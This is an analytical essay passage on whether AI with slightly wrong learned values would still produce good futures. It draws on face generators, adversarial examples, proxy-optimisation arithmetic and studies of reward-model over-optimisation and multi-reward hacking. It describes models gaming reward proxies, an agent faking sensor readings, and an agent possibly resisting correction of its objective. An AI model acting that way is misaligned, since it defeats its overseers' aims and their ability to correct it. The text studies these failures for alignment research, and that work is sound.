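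Someone who is unsure whether value adds or multiplies also can't simply average the two losses. If omitting one of ten dimensions loses 10% of the value on the additive view and 100% on the multiplicative one, averaging these to 55% assumes that the best future is equally important on both views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this way of matching up moral views arbitrary, and MacAskill adds in the comments that it looks natural only because of the notation. We can use gambles to set a scale within one view of what matters, but not to compare the scales of two different views.

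### What the argument needs in place of separability

The tolerance argument relies on an assumption about the size of losses, and a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine their size. The full assumption is that losing one dimension of value reduces total value by a bounded amount and that small shortfalls do not compound, when both are measured on a scale fixed independently of the argument.

The scale must be fixed independently because otherwise each side can choose the one that suits it. If a defender used the geometric mean and a critic used its hundredth power, they would rank futures the same way but disagree about the size of every loss. Choices between gambles are one way to fix the scale, but they also reflect how much people dislike risk.

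The loss from a missing dimension is bounded if a good part of the value remains without it. Additivity doesn't guarantee this if the dimension has most of the weight or can fall far below zero, as clean air did. Shortfalls do not compound if, when every dimension falls a little short, the total loss is not many times larger than the individual shortfalls. On Keeney and Raiffa's scale, this is true when the losses from removing each dimension separately don't add up to much more than 1.

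People who expect different errors need different parts of the assumption. If an agent's values omit something, the agent is safe only if the loss from omitting it is bounded. Grace expects learned values to be slightly wrong throughout but not to miss any dimension, so she doesn't need that bound as long as small shortfalls don't compound.

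## What does the comparison with AI-generated faces show?

Grace's main evidence that learned values would be only slightly wrong is that machines have already learned something complicated, the look of a human face. A face without a nose doesn't look like a normal face, so one could call faces fragile in the sense that Yudkowsky calls value fragile. But as Grace points out, image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. She looked at This Person Does Not Exist, a website that shows computer-generated portraits, and found almost none that were blatantly misshapen. She once saw a face made of neon green goo, but guesses that engineers could make such cases very rare if they cared. In her view, a system that learns from a lot of data makes different mistakes from a child drawing a face from memory, who might forget the nose, or an adult writing down human values from memory, who might forget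 boredom.

The comparison bears mainly on the learning premise, that values learned from data would differ only slightly from ours. Most of the replies concern the selection premise, because they are about what happens when a powerful agent searches for whatever scores highest by its learned values.

### How a generator learns that faces have noses

The website uses StyleGAN, a kind of generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator estimates the probability that a given picture is a photograph rather than the generator's output. Training adjusts the discriminator to make its estimates more accurate, and the generator to produce pictures that the discriminator rates as more likely to be photographs.

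Nobody has to define a nose for either network. If 1% of the generator's pictures lack noses and almost no photographs do, the other network can learn to use a missing nose to identify generated pictures, and training changes the generator until it stops producing them.

The same pressure applies to combinations of features. Suppose half the people in the photographs have two brown eyes and half have two blue ones, and a generator picks the colour of each eye separately. Each eye would look right on its own, but half of the faces would have one eye of each colour. If a face had ten such pairs of features, all ten would match in only one face in 1,024. A generator that produces convincing faces has therefore learned which features occur together.

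So the features of a face are complements, in that each one's effect on quality depends on the others. The Thatcher illusion, named after a doctored portrait of Margaret Thatcher, demonstrates this. The eyes and mouth are upside down in an otherwise upright face. Every part comes from a real face, but the whole looks grotesque. A scale that scored the eyes, mouth and nose separately would give this portrait full marks.

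The face comparison therefore doesn't presuppose that value is additive, meaning a sum of independent parts. The parts of a face depend heavily on one another, and machines learned to generate faces anyway. Any evidence that Grace treats value as additive would have to come from elsewhere.

But learning which combinations occur is easier than learning what each combination is worth. Photographs show complete faces, so a generator that imitates them never has to judge whether losing the nose is worse than losing both ears. An agent that divides limited resources among the dimensions of value has to make such comparisons, and its training data may not contain the answers. As with the ellipses that Dawes described, extreme combinations are rare, since few people have ever had plenty of happiness and no novelty. A system that learns from judgments about ordinary lives could add happiness and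 novelty when it should multiply them, and the data would provide little evidence of the error.

Looking at faces one at a time also can't reveal a lack of variety. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces little besides a few kinds of picture that fool the discriminator. If a generator drew the same perfect face over and over, every picture would pass Grace's test. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's mind without boredom. The faces on the website vary a great deal, so StyleGAN avoided the extreme version of this failure, but a milder version would be hard to spot. Grace displays eight portraits, which she says she didn't pick for their quality. If some kind of face makes up 1% of the population, even a perfect generator would leave it out of eight portraits 92% of the time, so its absence would not show that the generator fails to produce it.

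### Six-fingered hands

For years, image generators that drew convincing faces drew hands badly. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a blog post prompted by the image generator Stable Diffusion, describes hands with four or six fingers, two thumbs, or unnatural poses. It collects several explanations. Hands can take many poses and hold many kinds of object, and photographs usually hide part of them. They also tend to fill only a small part of a picture, so the generator's training images mostly show them at low resolution.

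One commenter, who had worked on image generators, added that faces are unusually easy to generate. They nearly always have two eyes, one nose and one mouth, and they usually face the same way. StyleGAN's training photographs were easier still, because its developers at Nvidia had aligned all the faces. The commenter's group tried other generators on cropped pictures of hands and never got flawless hands, although the faces were fine.

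A sixth finger is a much cruder mistake than a slightly odd skin tone, though it isn't an omission. The success with faces therefore shows what machine learning can do when good examples are plentiful and much alike. Human values may not meet those conditions. The post argues that philosophy has most of the features that made hands difficult, including a shortage of good training data, but lacks the features that made the problem solvable. Photographers can always take more pictures of hands, and anyone can see when a hand has six fingers, but good philosophy is harder to produce and to recognize. Working out what is valuable seems to involve the same difficulties, although people provide a huge amount of evidence every day about what they want.

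According to an update to the post, image generators later became much better at drawing hands, but the leading models that could process images still couldn't count fingers. Given a picture with eight fingers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered ten, and ChatGPT 4o answered twelve. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have no trouble with the task. Still, the errors show that producing good examples of something and judging them are different skills. Grace's portraits are evidence that models can produce good examples, but an agent that optimises an objective depends on being able to judge them.

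Wentworth suggested in the comments that generated landscapes may be just as bad as generated hands, and that people notice the hands because they are more sensitive to oddities there. The commenter who thought faces were easy disagreed, arguing that people are very quick to see a face but forgiving about how realistic it is. Both agree that "good" here means good enough for a human viewer.

### How good are generated faces?

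Some generated faces fool people and others don't, even when they come from the same program. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) required faces that people would reliably recognise as artificial. The researchers generated a varied set with Stable Diffusion, asked volunteers to classify each face, and kept those that the volunteers consistently judged to be artificial.

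Earlier studies found that people were often poor at the task. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which is about synthetic evidence in legal cases, describes two of them. In one, people frequently mistook synthetic faces for real ones and often did no better than chance. The other was a large study of images, audio and text in several countries, where people often performed at or below chance.

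Newer portraits aren't always so convincing. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people between August 2025 and January 2026. Each person saw 20 portraits, one at a time, and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. The portraits came from a pool of 70 photographs, 70 pictures by ChatGPT-4o and 70 by Google's Imagen 3. People were right 85.2% of the time on average, and the median score was 90%. Somebody who answered "AI" for every picture in the pool would be right about two thirds of the time. ChatGPT-4o's portraits were harder to recognise as AI-generated than Imagen 3's.

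*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports an average accuracy of only 54% on portraits. People needed more than ten seconds on average to do meaningfully better than chance, and they improved little over repeated sessions. The two results come from different pictures and different people, so we can't use them to determine whether generators are improving faster than viewers. Kim and Kim describe detection as a moving target, because people may learn what generated pictures look like while the generators improve.

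The clues people use to spot fake faces are more useful for Grace's argument than their success rate. In Kim and Kim's study, people most often mentioned a painting-like appearance, the texture and a general feeling. Phone users who relied on texture scored about 4 percentage points higher than those who didn't, after allowing for age, sex and other strategies. A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* recalled that the giveaways in older GAN portraits were usually outside the face, in an earring, a necklace or the background. These errors are much more like shortfalls than omissions, as Grace expected.

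However, none of these studies measures anything like a share of the best possible value. Whether an image looks like a photograph of a person is a pass-or-fail test, and a dull portrait can pass it while a lovely one fails because of its waxy skin. For the tolerance argument to succeed, a future shaped by learned values would have to be worth, say, 97% of the best one. A future that people would recognise as good might be worth 97% or only 30%, and the fact that generated faces have the right features doesn't show which. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even their common-sense utopia would fall far short of what is possible.

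A face generator is also trained to produce typical examples, because it learns by imitating photographs of typical people. If a system learned to produce futures as typical as StyleGAN's faces, the result would be something like ordinary history, including wars. There are no examples of near-perfect futures to train it on.

The comparison with faces could have counted against tolerance because of the uncanny valley, the idea that a figure that looks almost human is more disturbing than one that is plainly artificial. If value worked that way, improving an AI's values could make the future worse until they were nearly perfect. Kim and Kim think the uncanny valley is no longer a dependable defence against generated faces. They cite research in which people judged GAN faces more trustworthy than real ones, and other research in which people mistook some AI faces for human more often than they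 correctly identified real faces as human. Modern generators therefore seem to have got past the uncanny valley, if there was one, but we don't know whether value has anything similar.

### What would the most face-like picture look like?

When Grace published her essay in 2022, Ronny Fernandez asked several people at MIRI for their opinion of it. He thought its points about values were the strongest part. Nate Soares replied that he would take notice when the "allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Soares later explained that an AI may well be able to work out what a face is, but if we ask it for the most face-like thing possible, the result won't look much like a human face. He said this was only one of many objections.

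A commenter thought that Soares was confused about how generators work. StyleGAN starts from random numbers that follow a bell curve, so the single most probable setting is zero for all of them. If we use that setting, we get a perfectly normal face, and the commenter posted one to prove it. (Another commenter pointed out that the most probable list of numbers need not give the most probable picture, but expected the argument to survive.)

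The rejoinder was that a typical face is irrelevant. Somebody who wants a really good essay doesn't want the most probable one, which would be a single word or, if we correct for length, the same word repeated. They need a system that can tell how good an essay is, and whose judgment stays accurate when it searches for the essay with the highest score. This is right about optimisers. An agent that maximises a utility function looks for an extreme, whereas StyleGAN draws samples.

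Some of Soares's defenders suggested testing his claim on the discriminator, the half of the GAN that judges whether a picture is real. They predicted that the picture with the highest score would be horrifying. They may be right, but the discriminator is an odd choice for a measure of how face-like something is. In theory, once it has learned all it can, its estimate for a picture x is

p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)),

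where p(x) is how often x occurs among the photographs and g(x) is how often the generator produces it. If the generator matches the photographs perfectly, the two are equal and the estimate is ½ for every face. The discriminator then doesn't prefer any face to any other. For a picture that neither the photographs nor the generator ever contains, the formula gives 0/0, so training leaves the estimate undetermined. A search for the highest score is free to end up among exactly those pictures.

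### What happens when somebody maximises the score?

Image classifiers, which label pictures as faces, dogs or buses, are a fairer test of Soares's claim because they are meant to recognise things. Early attempts to maximise their scores support the claim. The best-known example is DeepDream, which Google engineers released in 2015. It changes a picture step by step to increase the activity of chosen parts of a classifier, and filled ordinary scenes with eyes and dogs' faces. The classifier scored the result as more dog-like than any photograph of a dog, but people would not mistake it for such a photograph.

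The changes can also be too small to see. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how making some of a picture's pixels very slightly darker and others very slightly lighter can make a classifier completely confident in a nonsensical label.

A simple calculation shows how such small changes can have such a large effect. Suppose a picture consists of a million brightness values between 0 and 1, and a classifier multiplies each by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. If we change every brightness value by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.01. If we instead choose each direction to suit the sign of the weight, nothing cancels out and the score rises by

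1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10.

The deliberate change has a thousand times the effect of the random one, although every pixel moves by the same small amount.

This is a problem for the tolerance argument. Grace expects learned values to be slightly wrong throughout, and errors of that kind mostly cancel out in an outcome that nobody selected for them, but an optimiser does select for them. The score in the example is a plain sum, so additivity gives no protection here. Having fewer dimensions would help. If the picture had only a hundred brightness values, the deliberate change would have ten times the effect of the random one. A future may well have fewer independent dimensions of value than a picture has pixels, and limited resources prevent an agent from pushing all of them at once.

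Classifiers needn't be this easy to fool. Training one on pictures altered to deceive it makes small changes less effective. When researchers then search for pictures that maximise its score, the results usually look much more like the intended object, so the highest-scoring picture need not be monstrous. But the classifier can still be fooled, and the training covers only the kinds of alteration researchers thought to include.

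### Staying close to what is typical

One defender of the face comparison agreed that maximising a classifier's score gives terrible pictures, and said that this was why nobody makes pictures that way any more. Diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs, start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture is left. With a technique called guidance, a second model steers each step towards pictures that fit the request. The result has to score well and also look like something from the training data. The defender thought that a future AI might plan in the same way, by combining a model of which futures are realistic with a model of which ones are good.

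We can see how this helps, and when it stops helping, with a small example. Suppose the system picks whatever has the highest value of

ln(probability) + w × score,

where w says how much the score counts. An ordinary face has a score of 10, and a meaningless pattern that happens to excite the classifier has a score of 40. The model of realistic pictures considers the pattern 10²⁰ times less probable than the face, which is a disadvantage of about 46 on the logarithmic scale. The pattern's advantage in the score is 30w, so the face wins as long as w is below about 1.5. When w is 2, the meaningless pattern wins.

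Actual diffusion models behave somewhat like this. Moderate guidance gives pictures that fit the request better, while very strong guidance reduces their variety and can make the colours garish. Retraining a generator to raise a learned score carries a similar risk, and researchers often add a penalty for straying too far from the original generator. The defender acknowledged the same trade-off in diffusion models that plan actions, where increasing the weight on the score gives plans with higher predicted utility but makes them less realistic.

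The critic replied that staying close to the typical works well for faces because faces are typical of the training data. Most good futures would look very strange to us now, so a system that sticks to familiar ones can't reach them. The critic also made a testable prediction that it would be very hard or impossible to get good faces from a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except those containing faces, even with a face classifier guiding it. The defender answered that people have little difficulty planning strange futures, and that an AI could keep retraining its model of the world on its own results.

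A quantiliser, the mild optimiser that Turner mentioned, shows what is at stake in this disagreement. Suppose it chooses at random from the best-looking 1% of typical futures, and one typical future in a million looks wonderful but is a disaster. Even if every such disaster is in that 1%, the chance of choosing one is only 1 in 10,000. An AI that always chose the best-looking future could be certain to choose a disaster.

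But staying safe in this way means giving up value. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's model with five factors, a future drawn at random from the top 1% is worth about 0.36 on average, compared with 1 for a perfect one. That is far better than the average of 0.03 for all futures, but the remaining loss is still large. The comparison with faces therefore suggests how a system with imperfect values could avoid disaster, whereas the conclusion of the tolerance argument is that it would get close to the best future. If the AI has to stay among typical futures to be safe, it may avoid disaster without getting close to the best.

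### Would an agent look for the highest score?

Some commenters thought the discussion missed the real problem, which was that a superintelligent AI would obviously understand human values, just as it would understand engineering, but might not care about them. One of Grace's defenders replied that, before modern machine learning, it was far from obvious that an AI could learn accurate models of human values before it became dangerous. The two sides argued at length about what Yudkowsky had meant in those years, without agreeing. The comparison with faces can't settle whether an AI would care about human values, because a face generator has no separate knowledge of faces that it might fail to use. Its training has shaped it only to produce them.

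Turner had a different objection to Soares. He argued that agents don't choose plans by maximising the activity of their own concepts. He said he wants a good relationship, not the one that would most strongly activate his concept of an awesome relationship. His values influence which plans he thinks of as well as which ones he picks, so a bizarre plan that exploited a flaw in his concept would probably never occur to him, and he wouldn't want to look for one.

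If Turner is right, a concept can be good enough to guide an agent even if it would fail under an extreme search. People seem to be an example. One commenter suspected that a picture designed to excite the face-detecting parts of a human brain as much as possible would look pretty strange too. Yet people get by with their concept of a face because nobody shows them such pictures.

Turner acknowledged a limit to his reply. If somebody showed him the bizarre plan, and it activated his concept more than any other plan, he would be very inclined to follow it. The protection therefore depends on the plan never coming up. A more capable agent considers more plans, and it may have competitors or users who propose plans to it. Whether it would avoid plans that exploit its own errors depends on how it thinks. Turner disputes that the systems we build will be maximisers, but his objection doesn't reduce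 the errors or challenge the argument about maximisers.

### Judging faces and judging futures

Fernandez later found a weakness in the comparison that is unrelated to how agents search. People are practically perfect at recognising faces, but not at recognising good worlds. We can see when a generator has drawn a bad face, but an AI's plan may look wonderful to us, and to any system that has learned to judge plans as we do, and still be awful.

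Fernandez developed the point in a recorded conversation with Ege Erdil, who was much less impressed by Grace's essay. Erdil thought it was clear that nobody would connect the face model to an arbitrarily powerful optimiser and let it rely on the model's understanding of faces. Fernandez said that he would trust the model to draw a face even if the world depended on it. Erdil replied that the model had been trained for that task, so its success there showed little about other uses.

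Erdil also expected that one or two in every million faces from the website would look very unrealistic. That hardly matters, because a bad face does almost no harm and shows the engineers what to fix. He contrasted this with tasks where a single mistake could be catastrophic, a distinction he credited to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If an AI made a million decisions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. An average error that is excellent for an image generator could therefore be far too high for an agent in control of the future.

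The portraits are a mild example of Fernandez's problem. They look like photographs of real people, but the people don't exist. GAN training rewards the generator for fooling a judge, and would do so just as much if we had wanted photographs of real people. We don't mind, because all we wanted from the website was a picture. The AI in Jenner and Treutlein's example also produces something that looks exactly right, by faking the readings on every sensor.

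This problem is probably more serious for some dimensions of value than for others. People can check whether everyone has enough to eat nearly as reliably as they can check whether a face has a nose, but they can't check in the same way whether a digital mind is conscious, since it might say it is whether or not that's true. Training on human judgments would then correct mistakes about food but not mistakes about consciousness, which is one of the things Yudkowsky thinks we must not lose.

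## Can a small learning error destroy a whole dimension of value?

Grace expects a learner to get every dimension of value slightly wrong but to omit none. But an agent can give up a dimension entirely even when its objective includes it, and the mistake behind this may hardly show in the agent's training data.

Suppose an agent has 2 units of resources to divide between happiness, x, and novelty, y, and the true value of the result is √(xy). The best plan gives each of them 1 unit, for a value of 1. The agent has learned from ordinary futures, in which x and y both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and its proxy is

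0.51x + 0.49y.

On those futures, the proxy is exactly right whenever x and y are equal. Its largest error is about 0.7%, at x = 1.1 and y = 0.9, where it gives a score of 1.002 and the true value is 0.995. Anyone who tested the agent on more futures of this kind would conclude that it had learned human values almost perfectly.

The agent optimises its proxy, which always adds 0.51 for a unit spent on happiness and 0.49 for a unit spent on novelty, so it spends everything on happiness. The proxy score rises from 1 to 1.02, and the true value falls from 1 to 0.

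| Happiness (x) | Novelty (y) | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.995 | 1.002 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.866 | 1.010 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.436 | 1.018 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.020 |

A second agent makes the same mistake about the weights but knows that value is a product. Its proxy is x^0.51 × y^0.49, so it spends 1.02 on happiness and 0.98 on novelty, and it loses 0.02% of the value. Happiness and novelty are complements in both cases, but the first agent loses all the value because its proxy adds them instead of multiplying them.

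The harm here comes from the additivity of the learned objective. The tolerance argument can reach its conclusion about the second agent without assuming that value is a sum. If value were a sum, say (x + y)/2, the first agent would make the same choice and lose nothing. A defender of tolerance needs a stronger learning premise, because they also have to show that the learner will get the form of value roughly right.

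The opposite mistake does less damage. Suppose that true value is 0.51x + 0.49y and an agent with the right weights multiplies the terms instead of adding them. It splits its budget almost evenly when it should spend everything on happiness, and loses about 2% of the best possible value. With two dimensions, this mistake never loses more than about 17%, whatever the weights. (If the larger weight is w, the agent achieves [w² + (1 − w)²]/w of the best value, which is lowest when w is about 0.71.) With ten dimensions, the loss can reach 52%. Designers who don't know which form is right therefore have some reason to prefer the product.

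### Would more data reveal the mistake?

In principle, ratings of ordinary futures could reveal the proxy's error, because the proxy ranks the split of 1.1 and 0.9 above the even one and the true ranking is the reverse. But the true values differ by only half a percentage point. If people's ratings of a future typically vary by 5 percentage points, it takes about 800 ratings of each future to make the difference twice its standard error. A single rating of the future with 1.9 units of happiness and 0.1 of novelty would be stronger evidence of the error, because the proxy predicts 1.018 and the true value is 0.436.

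More data therefore corrects this error quickly if it includes lopsided futures, and very slowly if it doesn't. But somebody has to think of those futures and judge them correctly. Ten dimensions give 45 pairs to check, and a hundred give 4,950.

Defenders of tolerance have a good answer, which is that people have been describing lopsided futures for a long time. Yudkowsky's verdict on the mind without boredom is in effect a rating of a future in which y is zero, and a language model trained on much of the internet was probably trained on that verdict too. But such verdicts might change only the system's information about people's opinions, and not what it optimises for.

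### A small average error can hide a large one

Engineers usually measure average error, which can be small even when a proxy is badly wrong about something rare. If a proxy overrates one out of a million example futures by 100 points and rates the rest correctly, its average error is only 0.0001 points.

A small average error gives a weak guarantee. Let ε be the average error and p the probability of the rarest future within the agent's reach.

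1. The regret is at most the error on the best future plus the error on the chosen one. This is the reasoning behind the 2ε bound.
2. Each of these errors adds at least p times its own size to the average.
3. So the two together can't exceed ε/p, and neither can the regret.

If the rarest reachable future has a probability p of one in a million among the training examples, keeping the regret below 1 point requires an average error of less than a millionth of a point. If the training examples never include some reachable future, p is zero and there is no guarantee. This was the case for the futures with hardly any novelty.

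A low average error therefore neither rules out disaster nor predicts it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that not every proxy becomes harmful, because the result depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

None of this depends on how the dimensions combine. But if they are complements, a learner that adds them up will overrate futures where one dimension is nearly missing, so the large errors are likely to be about those futures.

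### What do proofs about missing attributes assume?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot whose changes to the world settle down pushes every attribute missing from its objective to the lowest possible level. They assume only that a person's utility is continuous, that more of any attribute is always better, and that increasing any attribute uses up some of what is feasible. The proof of this first theorem doesn't use the person's utility, so it works equally well for sums, products and perfect complements.

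Additive separability is used in two places. The recommendation website example uses a plain sum, and one proposition uses additivity to give conditions under which the second theorem applies and things become arbitrarily bad. Those conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If anything, the assumption that more is always better fits complements poorly, since more happiness adds nothing to √(xy) when there is no novelty.

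The second theorem concerns worlds with what a peer reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell called an arbitrarily bad region. Complementarity alone doesn't create such a region. With √(xy), the agent can reduce the value to 0 but not below it.

Their theorems are about proxies that omit part of what we value. The proxy 0.51x + 0.49y includes both happiness and novelty, but optimizing it still drove novelty to its minimum because it treats happiness as a perfect substitute for novelty.

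### What if people keep correcting the objective?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who can replace the robot's objective at regular intervals or switch the robot off. These powers don't help if the robot might do anything that raises its score. It could destroy a vast amount of something its objective leaves out for a tiny gain in something the objective includes, so the safest plan is to switch it off immediately. They therefore add the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up one thing only to gain another.

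The person then lists the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. As long as the robot keeps the world close to its present state, any gain in these attributes is a real gain. When the world has changed enough for other attributes to matter more, the person writes a new list.

Suppose a society starts with 0.2 units of happiness and 1.8 of novelty, and true value is again √(xy). The society's value is 0.6, and a little more happiness adds nine times as much value as the same amount of extra novelty. So the person tells the robot to increase happiness and doesn't mention novelty. Value rises to 0.92 when the split is 0.6 and 1.4, and to 1 when it is even. If nobody changes the objective then, value falls back to 0.6 when only 0.2 units of novelty are left, and reaches zero when none is left.

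An objective that omits novelty was very useful for the first part of this journey. Grace's suggestion that people would manage well if power passed to AI slowly depends on something like this. But the repair requires people to keep paying attention and to know which attributes matter most at each stage. The robot mustn't change the world too quickly between corrections. It also mustn't interfere with people's ability to correct it, a requirement Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out themselves. An agent that has learned to value its present objective might well not meet that requirement.

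Also requiring the robot to leave unlisted attributes exactly as they are gives a stronger result. The process then ends at the best possible state, provided that the person keeps listing the attributes that currently matter most and least, and that the value function and the constraint both have the usual curvature. This result needs all the assumptions of both methods.

### What happens when people optimise a learned reward?

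Language models let researchers observe how a learned objective can fail when a system is trained to satisfy it. Developers often train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The real quality of the answers may not keep rising with their scores.

Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judgment and called its score the gold reward. They generated 100,000 comparisons with it, kept a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models on the rest. When they optimised answers for the smaller models' scores, the gold reward rose at first but later fell, even while those scores were still rising.

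One of their methods, best-of-n, writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the answers that this method selects and the original ones, which is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold reward fits the formula

d(α − βd),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how fast the proxy's errors catch up with it. The gain is largest when d is α/2β, and it has disappeared by the time d is twice as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

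They also compared their results with the mildest kind of error. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise both followed bell curves, answers with higher proxy scores would always have higher gold rewards on average. If the two varied equally, an answer 4 points above average on the proxy would be about 2 points above average on gold. Such errors make optimisation less effective but never harmful, which is roughly what we might hope for from values that are slightly wrong throughout. The gold reward actually fell, so either the noise had a different form or some other kind of failure was involved.

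But the gold reward is a single number, so a fall in it doesn't show whether the answers lost one quality completely or became a little worse in every way. The experiment only selected or trained chatbot answers, so it also doesn't show how bad a future could become if an agent optimised it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length, a plausible cause, did not reduce it and may have made it worse.

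#### The return on more comparisons

In the 2022 experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that point, more comparisons improved the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable improvement grows roughly as

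√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on how far the optimised system may move from the original, measured by KL divergence. So data and optimisation each limit the gain. If there is little data, optimising harder doesn't help, and the right amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of M.

When data is the limit, the gain grows very slowly. Doubling it requires quadrupling log M, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Going from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%.

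Aouad and colleagues derived the rule from a model in which the quality of each answer is independent of all the others, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. This excludes the generalisation that Grace expects from learners. However, Aouad and colleagues also tested the rule on real reward models, which do generalise. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. With noiseless comparisons, the rule explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the best gold reward. Plain log M did almost as well, so the experiments don't firmly establish the square root. They are evidence against faster growth, since a straight line in M explained only 57% of the variation for the smallest model.

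More data of the same kind therefore helps, but it is expensive. Fresh data is better because people can rate the new answers that optimisation has produced, where the errors are. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining a reward model with updated human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round gains less than the one before. Larger models don't remove the problem either. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest model still had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9% with clean data and the better reward design.

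The pessimism that Buckman and colleagues recommend can help here too. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy can fail when it optimises the reward that best fits people's comparisons, but succeeds when it optimises a pessimistic version, provided the data cover the relevant options well enough. In the example of happiness and novelty, pessimism would lower the estimated value of all the lopsided futures, which would keep the first agent near an even split. The agent would stay there even if value really were a sum and an unfamiliar, lopsided future were the best one.

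### Should an objective add its parts or multiply them?

Developers often combine several rewards, such as those for helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy. They usually do this with a weighted sum, which makes each reward a perfect substitute for the others.

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve mathematical problems, with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Over five training steps, one model's total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while its accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, neatly formatted, wrong answers. Its average accuracy on three sets of test problems fell from 55.9% before this training to 37.5% after it.

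This resembles an agent that abandons novelty, but the cause is different. A correct answer in the right format and length would have earned 3, and a wrong one at most 2, so the sum had the right maximum. The model failed to reach it because format and length were easier to learn than mathematics, and once most of its answers were wrong, it had few correct ones to learn from. With happiness and novelty, a perfect optimiser would reach the maximum, but that maximum is worthless.

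Their remedy keeps the sum but changes its weights during training, giving more weight to any reward that is low, unstable or failing to improve. Accuracy rose to 60.7%, while the format score was 70 instead of 94. With a second, weaker model, even the fixed sum raised accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%. When the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, the changing weights improved the overall score by less than 1 point out of 100. As in Dawes's studies of prediction, weights matter much less when the quantities being weighted are positively correlated.

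#### Lists of criteria

Many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria that another language model, the judge, uses to grade an answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. The first adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets. The second gives the judge the whole list and asks for a single overall score. With the second method, developers don't have to choose a formula, but they also don't get a clear statement of how one criterion trades off against another.

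With a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Suppose a medical rubric gives a weight of 5 to warning about a dangerous drug interaction and a weight of 1 to each of ten minor points. An answer that omits the warning but makes every minor point gets 10 out of 15, which is higher than the 9 for an answer that includes the warning and four minor points.

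*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a form of reward hacking and compares two ways of combining the criteria, while keeping the criteria and the optimiser the same. The alternative method groups the criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the warning were grouped with the minor points that depend on it, the answer without the warning would lose credit for the whole group. This method treats the criteria within a group as perfect complements but still adds up the groups' scores, so the designers have to decide which criteria belong together.

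All-or-nothing scoring has its own drawback, because it gives a near miss the same reward as a complete failure. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that even turning each verdict into a yes or no and counting the results produces many ties, which give a learner no guidance. The paper also finds that ordinary sums can give criteria unequal influence even when their official weights are equal. If a judge typically gives 0.9 or 0.1 on one criterion and 0.6 or 0.4 on another, the first has four times the effect of the second.

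#### Products in disguise

Multiplying rewards is harder than it sounds because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change how the model ranks answers, but it can change which answer has the highest product when rewards are multiplied. Suppose one answer scores 1 and 4 on two rewards, and another scores 2 and 2.5. The products are 4 and 5, so the second answer wins. If we add 10 to every score, the products become 154 and 150, and the first answer wins.

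*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) limits how far a high score in one respect can make up for a low score in another. It measures each score from a reference level, which someone has to choose, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the probability that the answer is good in that respect. It then adds the logarithms of these numbers, which ranks answers in the same order as multiplying the numbers would. For example, one answer might score 5 above the reference on helpfulness and 3 below it on harmlessness, while another scores 1 above on both. Their plain sums are equal, but after the transformation the products are about 0.05 and 0.53, so the balanced answer is rated much better.

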